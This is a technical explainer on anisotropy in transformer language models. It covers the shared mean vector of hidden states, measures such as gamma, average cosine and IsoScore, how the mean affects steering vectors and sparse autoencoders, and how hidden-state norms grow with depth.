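# Anisotropy and the shared mean direction of transformer hidden states

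## What the shared mean vector is

A transformer language model represents each token of its input (a word or a piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer to predict the next token. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. In many models, nearly all hidden states at a given layer contain the same large vector, called the shared mean vector and written μ. The differences between tokens are small changes on top of μ, so even unrelated tokens have hidden states that point in similar directions. This uneven spread of directions is called anisotropy.

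### Hidden states, length and direction

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of the Llama models, which strongly influenced later open models such as Qwen and Mistral. An embedding table supplies a starting vector for each token. Attention blocks, which move information between positions in the text, then alternate with feed-forward blocks, which work on each position separately. Each block computes its output from a rescaled copy of the hidden state and adds that output to the original. The hidden state at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier blocks, a running sum that researchers call the residual stream. If an early block adds the same vector to every token's hidden state, that vector stays in every later hidden state unless a later block adds its opposite.

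The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so its norm tends to grow. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and found that norms grew with depth, to an extreme degree in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is the dot product of the vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries) divided by the product of their norms. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

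Because norms grow, a normalization operation rescales each block's input to a steady size. RMSNorm, used in Llama, divides the hidden state by its norm and multiplies it by √d, where d is the number of entries. LayerNorm, the older operation used in GPT-2, first subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry, then rescales in the same way. Gupta and colleagues show that this subtraction removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1). Both operations usually end with learned adjustments to each coordinate.

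LayerNorm does not remove the shared mean μ. It subtracts the average of one token's entries, whereas μ is an average over tokens, taken separately for each entry. Suppose every token has a hidden state close to (10, 0, 0, 0). LayerNorm subtracts about 2.5 from each entry, leaving every token close to (7.5, −2.5, −2.5, −2.5), so the tokens still share a large vector. This subtraction would remove μ completely only if μ lay along (1, 1, …, 1), and Gupta and colleagues found that hidden states have on average almost no component in that direction, even in models with RMSNorm. RMSNorm's rescaling multiplies each vector by a positive number, so it doesn't change any cosine similarity.

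### One vector plus a remainder

Take the hidden states of many tokens at one layer and let μ be their average. Then any hidden state x splits as

x = μ + (x − μ).

The first term is the same for every token, while the second varies and averages to zero. Any collection of vectors can be written this way, so the decomposition assumes nothing about the model. How long μ is compared with the typical remainder is an empirical question. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) expresses this as γ, the norm of μ divided by the norm of the vector of per-dimension standard deviations.

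A two-dimensional example shows how a long μ affects cosine similarity. It starts with the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which are centered on zero. Any two are either at right angles or opposite. The example then adds the same vector to all four points and recomputes the similarities.

| Pair before the shift | No shift | μ = (2, 0) | μ = (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0.89 | 0.995 |
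| (0, 1) and (0, −1) | −1 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | −1 | 1 | 1 |

After the longer shift, the two points in every pair lie in nearly the same direction from zero, even those that began as opposites. The shift changes these angles but not the differences between points, so the points that started at (0, 1) and (0, −1) are still 2 apart.

The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. If two hidden states are μ + a and μ + b, their dot product is ‖μ‖² + μ·(a + b) + a·b. For two tokens drawn independently, the terms containing a and b average to zero, so the average dot product is ‖μ‖², the squared length of the shared vector, whatever the tokens mean.

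### Three claims under one name

Writers on anisotropy often conflate three claims about hidden states. The first is that the vectors share an offset, meaning that μ is long. The second is that they vary mostly in a few directions, so that after subtracting μ, a few principal components account for most of the variance. The third is that a few coordinates are very large.

Any of these can hold without the others. A round cloud of points far from zero has an offset but no preferred direction of variation. A cigar-shaped cloud centered on zero varies mostly along one line, but random pairs of its points have an average dot product of zero. Only the claim about coordinates depends on the axes. Rotating the whole space can turn one very large entry into many moderate ones, but it doesn't change the length of μ or the variance along each principal component.

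Word vectors, which came before transformers and give each word one fixed representation, have a shared offset and a few dominant directions. *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) subtracted the offset from several 300-dimensional sets and found that much of what remained lay in about eight dimensions. However, no single coordinate stands out. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) split the average cosine similarity of random tokens into the contribution of each coordinate. The largest contribution in the Word2Vec vectors was 3%, while one to five coordinates dominated in the transformers tested. In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.

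A coordinate like that is called an outlier dimension. It is large on nearly every token, so it is part of μ. Massive activations, by contrast, are extreme values at a few coordinates of a few tokens, often the first token of the text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* traces them in Llama and Qwen models to one or two early blocks that inject the extreme values and a few late blocks that cancel them. Massive activations can produce similar effects to the others. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) points out that a single such token can have a much larger norm than the rest and so give the matrix of hidden states one dominant singular value, meaning that one direction accounts for most of the matrix's total squared length. Such a token also distorts the average. If one token in a hundred has a norm of 1,000, it alone adds a vector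 of length 10 to μ, even if the other ninety-nine have no direction in common.

Sometimes all the effects coincide. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, trained a small Qwen3 model and examined the inputs to a late feed-forward block. The mean vector had a cosine similarity of nearly 0.99 with the top singular direction. In deep layers late in training, the mean also accounted for about 95% of the squared size of the typical entry among the largest 0.1%. The 95% figure is more informative, because Cao and colleagues computed the singular directions without first subtracting the mean, and in uncentered data a long enough μ necessarily becomes the top direction. The alignment therefore confirms that the offset is large, but doesn't show that tokens differ from one another along it.

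### From word vectors to transformers

Researchers first found the offset in word vectors. In the sets Mu and Viswanath examined, its length was between about a sixth and a half of the average length of a word vector. For GloVe, the offset's length was 3.15 and the average was 8.30. The dominant directions left after removing the offset largely tracked word frequency. Removing both the offset and these directions improved the vectors' scores on word-similarity tests.

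In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) found that the word embeddings of a transformer trained for English–German translation were crowded into a narrow cone, with positive cosine similarity between almost every pair. They called this degeneration and attributed it to rare words. Each training step moves the embedding of the correct next word toward the current hidden state and the embeddings of all other words away from it. A rare word is hardly ever the correct one, so almost all of its updates push it away, in much the same direction as every other rare word.

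*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) then found the cone in the hidden states of nearly every layer of BERT, GPT-2 and the earlier recurrent model ELMo. It made the average cosine similarity between random words the usual measure of anisotropy, and suggested that the effect might be inherent in putting words in context.

The cone is partly a result of measuring directions from zero. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, credit Biś and colleagues (2021) with showing that token embeddings spread almost evenly around a center that has shifted away from zero. A ball of radius 1 centered 10 units from zero fits inside a cone that opens less than 6 degrees to either side of its axis. Measured from zero, its points all lie in nearly the same direction, even if they are spread evenly around the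 ball's center. Shifting the ball doesn't change the distances between its points, so the term "degeneration" misleadingly suggests that the embeddings have collapsed onto one another.

That result concerns embedding tables and may not hold for hidden states. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the coordinates farthest from zero also had disproportionately high variance, which would not happen in a round cloud that had only been shifted. The rare-word explanation also has limits. According to *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), models that work on single characters or bytes, and so have no long tail of rare words in their vocabulary, seem to be even more anisotropic than word-piece models. Anisotropy also varies among current models. In a comparison of six large ones, *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports about 60 times as much anisotropy in GPT-OSS-120B as in the next most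 anisotropic model.

### What goes wrong in practice

The shared mean most obviously distorts similarity scores. Suppose a word's hidden states in two sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.95, which seems high. If random words at that layer average 0.99, as Ethayarajh points out, the two uses of the word are less alike than two random words are on average.

The shared mean causes the same problem for steering vectors, which are added to hidden states to change what the model writes. A simple way to make one is to average the hidden states over texts of the desired kind, but that average includes μ. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, made such vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories in GPT-2 XL and listed the five vocabulary items with the largest dot product with each vector. All three lists were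 the same: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense", "fateful". After they subtracted the mean over general training text, the fantasy list began with "enchanted" and the sports list included "victorious".

The shared mean also interferes with a third tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which researchers use to find out what a hidden state represents. An SAE is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each hidden state from a constant bias vector plus a few dictionary entries chosen for that token. Researchers hope that each entry, or latent, will correspond to one recognizable concept. A latent becomes active when the hidden state lies far enough along the direction it detects, and these directions are random at the start of training. If μ is long, it largely determines which latents are active at that point. Latents that point along μ are active on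 every token. Those that point against it are never active, and because these "dead" latents receive no training signal, they tend to stay dead.

Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with identical settings on different models and got almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. Subtracting the mean beforehand reduced the share of AlphaFold3 latents that were dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) describes a more direct test, which artificially lengthened the offset while holding the overall size of the inputs fixed. As the offset grew, so did the share of latents dead after training. The danger is milder for language models than the AlphaFold3 figure suggests. Simon and colleagues could train an SAE without dead latents on every language model they tried, although they used only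 one middle layer from each.

### Information or artifact

All of these remedies subtract μ, which may discard something the model uses. Jorgensen and colleagues treat μ as a bias that contains nothing specific to the input text. Timkey and van Schijndel go further and call anisotropy an artifact of cosine similarity's sensitivity to a few coordinates. They set single coordinates to zero in the last four layers of their models and found that the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that most affected the predictions.

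*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), however, collects reasons not to regard anisotropy as merely a defect. For example, a fully even space does not always suit representations that form clusters, and concentration in a few directions may help a model generalize. Massive activations may similarly be useful. Sun and colleagues describe them as working like "implicit parameters", constants that the model stores in its hidden states instead of its weights, but they also found that changing the architecture can suppress them without making the model worse at predicting text.

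Some of the disagreement comes from the word "information". μ is the same for every token, so it contains no information that distinguishes one token from another. A model may still depend on μ, and would then fail if someone removed it from the running network, even though subtracting it from saved hidden states for analysis does no harm. Although μ is constant, tokens can lie at different distances along its direction, and those distances could follow something about the text, such as word frequency or position, or could be noise.

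## Measuring the shared vector

A researcher has to estimate μ before testing whether a model depends on it. The estimate varies with where in the network the hidden states come from, which text the model reads and which tokens the average includes. Papers differ on all three, so the same model can look strongly anisotropic in one paper and only mildly anisotropic in another.

### Collecting the hidden states

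The first step is to choose a layer and the exact point at which to record its states. At any depth, one can record either the residual stream or the normalized copy that the next block takes as input. These give different results because normalization changes the lengths of the vectors, and the learned adjustments that follow it stretch some coordinates more than others. For GPT-2 and Llama, Hugging Face's Transformers, a standard library for running open models, returns the last layer's states after the final normalization but the earlier layers' states straight from the residual stream. A jump at the end of a layer-by-layer plot may therefore come partly from this difference in where the states are recorded.

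μ is an average over a particular corpus, so the corpus should resemble the text that the researcher wants to study. Published measurements have used very different corpora. Ethayarajh used sentences from semantic-similarity tests, while Timkey and van Schijndel used random Wikipedia articles split into pieces of 128 tokens. Simon and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through each model, using web text for the language models.

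The average should usually exclude some positions. Padding tokens contain no text and serve only to make all texts in a batch the same length, but the model still computes hidden states for them. The first token of a text is real text, but its hidden state is unusual. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine similarity above 0.99 between tokens in first position, compared with 0.623 between tokens elsewhere. In models with massive activations, the first token can also have a far larger norm than the rest, and its effect on μ then depends on how the researcher split the text. A first token with a norm of 1,000 adds a vector of norm 7.8 to μ if the texts are 128 tokens long, but only about 1 if they are 1,024 tokens long. μ is therefore worth computing both with and without first tokens.

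In one pass through the data, a running sum and a running sum of squares give each coordinate's mean and standard deviation. The means form the vector μ, and the standard deviations form a vector σ, whose norm ‖σ‖ measures the overall spread. The sums need 32-bit or 64-bit precision because in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that models often run in, neighboring values near 180 are 1.0 apart. If a coordinate's mean is much larger than its spread, subtracting a rough estimate of μ from every state beforehand avoids rounding errors in the variance.

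Estimating μ doesn't take many tokens. With n independent tokens, the estimate has an error of about ‖σ‖/√n. If ‖σ‖ is 20 and n is 10,000, the error is about 0.2, which is negligible if μ has length 30. Tokens from the same document resemble one another, so the real error is larger, and many short documents are better than a few long ones.

The last step is to repeat the measurement on a second corpus. Two estimates from the same kind of text should differ by about ‖σ‖√(2/n), or 0.28 in this example. A much larger difference means that μ depends on the text. It is better to report the length of the difference as a fraction of ‖σ‖ than to report the cosine similarity between the two estimates, which can be close to 1 even when the difference is large. For example, if both estimates have length 30 and they differ by a vector of length 6, their cosine similarity is 0.98, but the difference is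 30% of ‖σ‖, so centering with the wrong estimate would leave a substantial offset.

### How γ, R and the average cosine relate

The ratio γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖ divides the norm of the shared vector by the spread around it. Cao and colleagues instead use R, which divides ‖μ‖ by the root-mean-square norm of the hidden states. Most other papers report the average cosine similarity of random pairs of hidden states. If the hidden states all have similar norms, any one of these numbers determines the other two.

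For two tokens drawn independently, the average dot product is ‖μ‖². The average squared norm follows from splitting each state into μ and a remainder. The average squared length of the remainder is the sum of the variances of the coordinates, which is ‖σ‖². The cross term between μ and the remainder averages to zero. Therefore

average of ‖x‖² = ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖².

If all the norms are about equal, the product of two norms, by which cosine similarity divides the dot product, is close to the average squared norm, and so

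average cosine ≈ ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖²) = γ² / (1 + γ²) = R².

If ‖μ‖ = 30 and ‖σ‖ = 20, the root-mean-square norm is √1,300, or about 36, with γ = 1.5, R ≈ 0.83 and an average cosine of about 0.69. An average cosine of c corresponds to γ = √(c/(1 − c)). γ is more useful when anisotropy is extreme, because the average cosine is then close to 1 and changes little even when γ changes a lot. A reported average of 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995 before rounding, which corresponds to a γ between about 8 and 14.

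The approximation fails when norms are very unequal. Cosine similarity divides each vector by its own norm, so long vectors count no more than short ones, whereas γ and R use the raw lengths. To show the size of this effect, we can change the example so that 99% of the states have a norm of 36 and the other 1% have a norm of 1,000. These longer states all point in the same direction, at right angles to the original μ.

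| Statistic | All norms equal | One token in 100 has norm 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ‖μ‖ | 30 | 31 |
| ‖σ‖ | 20 | 102 |
| γ | 1.5 | 0.31 |
| R | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| ‖μ‖ divided by the mean norm | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Average cosine | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The long tokens barely change ‖μ‖ but multiply ‖σ‖ by five, because variance squares every deviation. The formula γ²/(1 + γ²) now gives an average cosine of 0.09, but the true value is 0.68. The ratio in the fifth row comes from *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026). It resembles R but uses the ordinary mean of the norms, so a few long tokens affect it less.

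Scaling every hidden state to length 1 before computing μ and σ makes the relation exact. Each squared norm is then 1, so the average cosine of independent tokens equals the squared length of the mean. In the table's second case, γ computed this way is 1.45, close to the original 1.5.

Simon and colleagues do almost the same thing when they apply LayerNorm to each token's hidden state before measuring γ. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the hidden state's coordinates, but this should change little because hidden states have almost no component in the direction it removes. They normalize because the length of a hidden state doesn't affect which SAE latents respond most strongly to it at the start of training, so a statistic meant to describe that response shouldn't depend on length either.

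Normalizing the hidden states first can make γ much larger. Across the layers of GPT-2, γ after LayerNorm was typically 2.5 times the raw value, and at most 4.3 times. For ModernBERT-Large, a newer text encoder, the typical ratio was 4.3 and the largest was 10.7. For ESM3, a protein model whose tokens have similar norms, the typical ratio was only 1.1. Comparing γ between papers therefore requires checking whether each one normalized the states. Raw γ is the right measure for subtracting μ from unnormalized states, and normalized γ is the right one when only directions matter.

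### Published values

Ethayarajh's 2019 measurements of GPT-2 are the best known. The average cosine similarity between random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 through 8, then rose steeply to nearly 1 in the final layer, 12. In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel sampled 500,000 token pairs from the same model and found averages of 0.64 in layer 11 and 0.885 in layer 12.

In *IsoScore*, Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) also found lower average cosines than earlier work. They used 250,000 pairs and suspected that the earlier figures, some from as few as 1,000 pairs, were distorted by sampling noise. But a cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the average of 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of at most 0.032, which is too small to explain a large gap. Differences in the text, the reading point or the choice of tokens are more likely causes.

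Anisotropy varies widely among newer models. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) measured 21 models on parallel sentences in ten languages, using 5,000 random pairs per layer. The average cosine was above 0.85 at mid-depth, and in most model families it dropped sharply in the last two layers. Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B, both released in 2025, had some of the highest values. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports average cosines above 0.90 between unrelated questions for several Qwen-family models.

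*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) reports much lower values for two models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The paper uses only the last token of each of 10,000 Wikipedia prompts.

| Model | Source | Average cosine | Implied γ, unit-length states |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layers 2–8 | Ethayarajh | about 0.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | Timkey and van Schijndel | 0.885 | 2.8 |
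| Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | Schulte and Rügamer | about 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Schulte and Rügamer | about 0.8 | 2 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | Holmström and colleagues | 0.95 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, SmolLM3-3B | Holmström and colleagues | 0.99 | about 10 |

The gap between Llama or Mistral and Pythia is probably real, since the same people measured all three in the same way. Comparisons between sources are less reliable. Even for GPT-2, Simon and colleagues report γ below 1, which would put the average cosine below 0.5. The 60-fold difference that *Kronecker Embeddings* found between GPT-OSS-120B and other models doesn't belong in this table because it concerns input embeddings rather than hidden states.

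Measurements also disagree because some use a vector for each token and others use one for a whole text. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* averages the hidden states within each code sample before comparing samples. Averaging preserves μ but shrinks the remainders, which partly cancel. If a sample contains T tokens with independent remainders, γ grows by a factor of √T. A token-level average cosine of 0.2 (γ = 0.5) would become 0.96 (γ = 5) after averaging over 100 tokens. Real tokens in one text are related, so the increase is smaller, but a pooled figure is still weak evidence about individual tokens.

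There is also no standard profile across layers. Schulte and Rügamer found nearly flat curves. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) describes a sudden rise at the second layer of Llama models, then a fall, a stable middle and another rise toward the end, where Holmström and colleagues mostly saw a drop. A measurement at one layer therefore can't stand in for measurements at the others.

### When a few coordinates set the cosine

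A high average cosine may come from a handful of coordinates. When norms are similar, coordinate i contributes about μᵢ²/‖μ‖² of the average, which we can compute directly from μ. Squaring makes these shares very uneven. Rudman and colleagues found that the entries of μ in GPT-2 range from about −32 to 198.

Timkey and van Schijndel found that three of the 768 coordinates in GPT-2's last layer contributed 97% of the average cosine similarity, and one of them contributed 76%. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed at least 99%.

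The dominant coordinates raise the average cosine and also determine which pairs of tokens look similar. Timkey and van Schijndel tested their effect by deleting them, recomputing the cosines and measuring how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained. With one coordinate removed, the new cosines explained 4.6% of the variation in layer 11 of BERT and 2.8% in layer 12 of XLNet. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82% with one coordinate removed and 23% with three removed. The dominant coordinates affect which pairs look similar because their values vary a great deal from token to token, as well as being large on average. A large but constant coordinate would raise every cosine by roughly the same amount and leave the most similar pairs the most similar.

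The two researchers compared the models' similarity scores with human ratings of 4,577 word pairs to find out whether the vectors held hidden useful information. They built each word's vector by averaging its hidden states over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences. They then standardized the vectors by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Standardizing brought the scores closer to the human ratings in all but the early layers of BERT. The last layers, which had seemed to represent word meaning badly, now did about as well as the middle ones.

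Subtracting the mean without rescaling also helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. There, a few coordinates still had very high variance after centering, so they still dominated the cosine. Centering brings the average cosine close to zero almost by construction, so a near-zero average doesn't show that the similarity scores are reliable. Repeating the deletion test on the centered states would show whether a few coordinates still dominate the scores.

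### Measures that ignore the mean

Rudman and colleagues object to the average cosine for a more basic reason. They define a set of vectors as isotropic if its variance is the same in every direction, and the mean has no bearing on that. Their measure, IsoScore, uses only the variances λ₁, …, λ_d along the d principal components. They present it as a series of steps, but the algebra reduces to

k = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²), IsoScore = (k − 1)/(d − 1).

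Here k is an effective number of dimensions. It equals d if the variances are all equal and 1 if all the variance lies along one line. For a two-dimensional cloud with variances 3 and 1, k is 16/10 = 1.6 and IsoScore is 0.6.

Adding a constant vector to every point leaves IsoScore unchanged. Rudman and colleagues demonstrated this by moving a round ten-dimensional cloud steadily away from the origin. IsoScore stayed at 1, while the average cosine rose toward 1, as if the cloud were becoming anisotropic. By their definition it was not, so they conclude that the average cosine doesn't measure isotropy. But IsoScore can't be used to find the length of μ, because it doesn't depend on the mean.

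Two models can score the same on one kind of measure and very differently on the other. Holmström and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.99 for both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B. They also counted the principal components needed to capture 98% of the variance at the layer where each model's languages overlapped most. The count was 3,477 for OPT and 2 for Qwen3. Both models have a long μ, but OPT's states vary around it in thousands of directions, while nearly all the variation in Qwen3's states lies in two.

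A count as low as 2 may not describe ordinary tokens. In the worked example where one token in a hundred has a high norm, the direction of those tokens accounts for 96% of the variance. A few massive activations could have the same effect in Qwen3, and recomputing the spectrum without high-norm tokens would show whether they do.

Rudman and colleagues found IsoScores below 0.18 in every layer of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT, with no marked decline from early to late layers. The usual claim that anisotropy grows with depth, which is based on average cosines, may therefore be true of the shared offset but not of the spread around it.

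A low IsoScore can also mean that the data form groups. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, adjusted word and sentence vectors to make them easier to classify. As the vectors formed tighter clusters, their IsoScores fell, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98 across four tasks. A set of vectors can be isotropic and still have well-defined clusters, although the paper argues that it can't. For example, four equal, tight clusters centered on (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have the same variance in both directions, so their IsoScore is 1. The paper's claim does hold when there are far fewer clusters than dimensions, because c tight clusters can spread over at most c − 1 directions. Hidden states with thousands of dimensions and a few dozen strong groupings would score low for that reason alone.

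Reporting both the average cosine and IsoScore avoids much of the confusion. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) reports both, using 1,000 token pairs per layer for the average cosine and 5,000 tokens for IsoScore. IsoScore needs the larger sample because it depends on the variance in every direction. With N tokens, the estimate of 1/k is too high by about 1/N. If the variance were equal in all 4,096 dimensions, 5,000 tokens would give an IsoScore of about 0.55 instead of 1. If k is 10, the error is negligible, so small samples are mainly a problem for claims that a layer uses many dimensions.

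### Centered and uncentered spectra

Many papers describe anisotropy by the share of the data that lies along one leading direction. The meaning of that share depends on whether they subtract μ first. In centered data, the leading direction is the first principal component, along which tokens differ most. In uncentered data, it is the top singular vector of the matrix of hidden states, which is often the direction of μ.

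For any direction v of length 1, the average squared projection of the hidden states onto v is

(variance along v) + (v·μ)².

The top singular vector is the direction that maximizes this sum. The sum is at least ‖μ‖² along the direction of μ, so it must be at least ‖μ‖² along the top singular vector too. The variance term can't exceed λ₁, the variance along the first principal component, so the squared cosine similarity between the top singular vector and μ is at least 1 − λ₁/‖μ‖². In the example with ‖μ‖ = 30 and ‖σ‖ = 20, if the first principal component accounts for a tenth of the variance, then λ₁ is 40 and the cosine similarity is at least about 0.98, regardless of the first principal component's direction.

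By the same reasoning, the leading direction accounts for at least R² of the total squared length, or 69% in this example, even if the tokens spread evenly around μ. A dominant singular value in uncentered data may therefore reflect only a high average cosine.

Cao and colleagues write μ as a weighted sum of all the singular vectors. Each vector's weight is its singular value times a coefficient that measures how consistently the tokens' components along that vector have the same sign. When most tokens have the same sign along the top singular vector and mixed signs along the others, the contributions from the others cancel and μ points along the top one.

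A paper's terminology doesn't reliably show whether it centered the hidden states. Ethayarajh measures how much of the variation in one word's hidden states a single direction can explain, and calls that direction the first principal component, but the definition uses the singular values of the word's hidden states and includes no centering step. Without centering, much of the "explained variance" would come from μ and from the word's own average vector. Ethayarajh subtracts the same statistic for randomly chosen words as a baseline, and the adjusted share averages below 5%.

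*The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the mean, then measures anisotropy as the first principal component's share of the variance. In models that generate text, including GPT-2, Llama-2 and several OPT models, this share followed a bell-shaped curve across layers, highest in the middle. Ethayarajh had found GPT-2 most anisotropic in its last layer. These findings can both be right, because μ may be longest relative to the spread in one layer while the spread is most concentrated along one direction in another. Massive activations could also explain the bell shape. Early blocks add them and late blocks cancel them, so a few extreme tokens could supply most of the variance in the middle layers.

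## Accounting for norms that grow from layer to layer

In most transformers, the norms of hidden states grow with depth, often severalfold between an early layer and a late one. This growth complicates comparisons between layers and changes how strongly a vector of a given size affects the model. It doesn't by itself make the hidden states more anisotropic, because μ and the differences between tokens can grow at the same rate.

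### How fast norms grow

In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, the norm grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, for a total factor of about 4.9. The rate is nearly constant and holds across dozens of prompts. OPT, GPT-Neo and Pythia models show similar trends, while the norm in GPT-2 small and DistilGPT-2 grows faster than exponentially. The first token's norm instead rises sharply in the early layers and then follows an irregular curve. In some models from EleutherAI, which made GPT-Neo and Pythia, the norm also falls in the last two layers.

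*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) considers layers that each add an independent vector of length 1. The squared lengths add up, so the norm after L layers is about √L, which is slower than exponential growth. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives the same growth rate for transformers that normalize before each block. At that rate, the norm would rise by about 10% from layer 5 to layer 6 but only 1.2% from layer 41 to layer 42. To sustain 4.5% growth per layer, later layers must add longer vectors or vectors that point more in the direction of the existing hidden state.

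If a layer's output has r times the norm of the hidden state and a cosine similarity of c with it, the norm grows by a factor g, where

g² = 1 + 2rc + r².

To increase the hidden state's norm by 4.5%, an output at right angles to it must be about 0.30 times as long as the hidden state (r ≈ 0.30), while an output in the same direction must be only 0.045 times as long. The outputs in GPT2-XL are too short to produce the observed growth at right angles, so they must point partly in the direction of the hidden state.

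Some of the growth comes from the weights. Each attention head multiplies its input by a value matrix and an output matrix, and in GPT2-XL the norm of the product of these two matrices rises with depth at about the same rate as the norm of the attention outputs. The growth of the feed-forward outputs is harder to explain. When the feed-forward blocks receive random inputs of a fixed size, their outputs grow at the observed rate from layer 30 to layer 43, yet none of their weight matrices grows that fast. The share of active neurons also rises exponentially from about layer 5 to layer 20. But random inputs are an imperfect substitute for real hidden states because they activate about four times as many neurons.

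### Why normalization permits growth

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that each block receives a rescaled copy of the hidden state, so its computation depends far more on the state's direction than on its scale. A growing norm therefore does little direct harm.

The same rescaling makes old content hard to delete. Suppose an early block writes a vector v of norm 10 into two tokens, whose hidden states later have norms of 100 and 200. After rescaling, v is half as large in the second token as in the first. If a later block writes −v in proportion to the amount of v it receives, and this removes v exactly from the first token, it removes only half of v from the second. To delete v from both, the block needs each token's norm before rescaling, which the rescaled hidden state doesn't directly contain (though a constant offset could in principle reveal it). Outweighing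 v is easier, since later blocks only have to write longer vectors. Exponential growth in the norm may therefore be a way to reduce old content's share of the hidden state.

Little direct evidence supports this explanation. Growing weights partly explain how the norm increases, but not why training favors the increase. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) points out that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, discourages this growth. If norms grow anyway, the growth might be useful enough to outweigh the penalty. But training setups often exempt the learned scale factors in the normalization operations from weight decay, and these factors can then lengthen a block's output without incurring the penalty. *Learning in Compact Spaces* considers them the likely source of the large outputs.

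Exponential growth might also arise without serving any special purpose, since repeated operations often make quantities grow or shrink exponentially, as when gradients explode or vanish during training. The comparison with gradients is weaker here because normalizing before each block leaves every block's output directly connected to the final layer, which largely prevents vanishing gradients.

Models can also cancel content in some cases. A start-of-text token can attend only to itself, so its hidden state is the same in every text and later blocks can learn exactly what to subtract. For ordinary tokens, Csordás and colleagues compared each layer's output with the hidden state it modified in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten math problems. After an initial phase, the outputs of layers in the first half of the model mostly pointed against the existing hidden state, which suggests that these layers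 were partly erasing it. From around the middle, the layers reinforced it instead.

The norm can grow even when a layer partly erases the existing hidden state. With r = 0.3 and c = −0.1, the formula above still gives an increase of about 1.5%. We therefore can't conclude from a rising norm that a model is unable to delete information.

### What happens to early outputs

Suppose a block adds a vector of norm 5 to a hidden state of norm 100. The vector's norm is 5% of the hidden state's, and if the two are at right angles, adding the vector turns the hidden state by about 3 degrees. If the hidden state's norm grows by 5% per layer, it reaches 432 after 30 layers, and a vector of norm 5 is then about 1.2% of it. A block at that depth would have to add a vector of norm 22 to turn the hidden state as far.

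The calculation assumes that no later block writes in the same direction. A later block can also amplify an early output, so early content doesn't necessarily fade at the rate the norm grows.

A layer's output can still matter after growth in the norm has reduced its relative size. When each block in GPT2-XL receives only the outputs of the k most recent layers, the model's prediction loss is nearly 9 for the smallest k and approaches its normal value of 3.14 as k increases. The loss falls most steeply between k = 10 and k = 25. At 4.5% growth per layer, a vector written 25 layers earlier has lost two-thirds of its relative size. The test probably understates the importance of distant outputs, because a limit of 25 layers changes the inputs of only about half the blocks.

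Growing norms also reduce the influence of late layers unless their outputs grow too. Csordás and colleagues found that layer outputs in Llama 3.1 70B, measured relative to the hidden state, held steady through the first half, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on later computations or on the predictions for future tokens, but it did change the prediction for the current token, so these layers are still useful.

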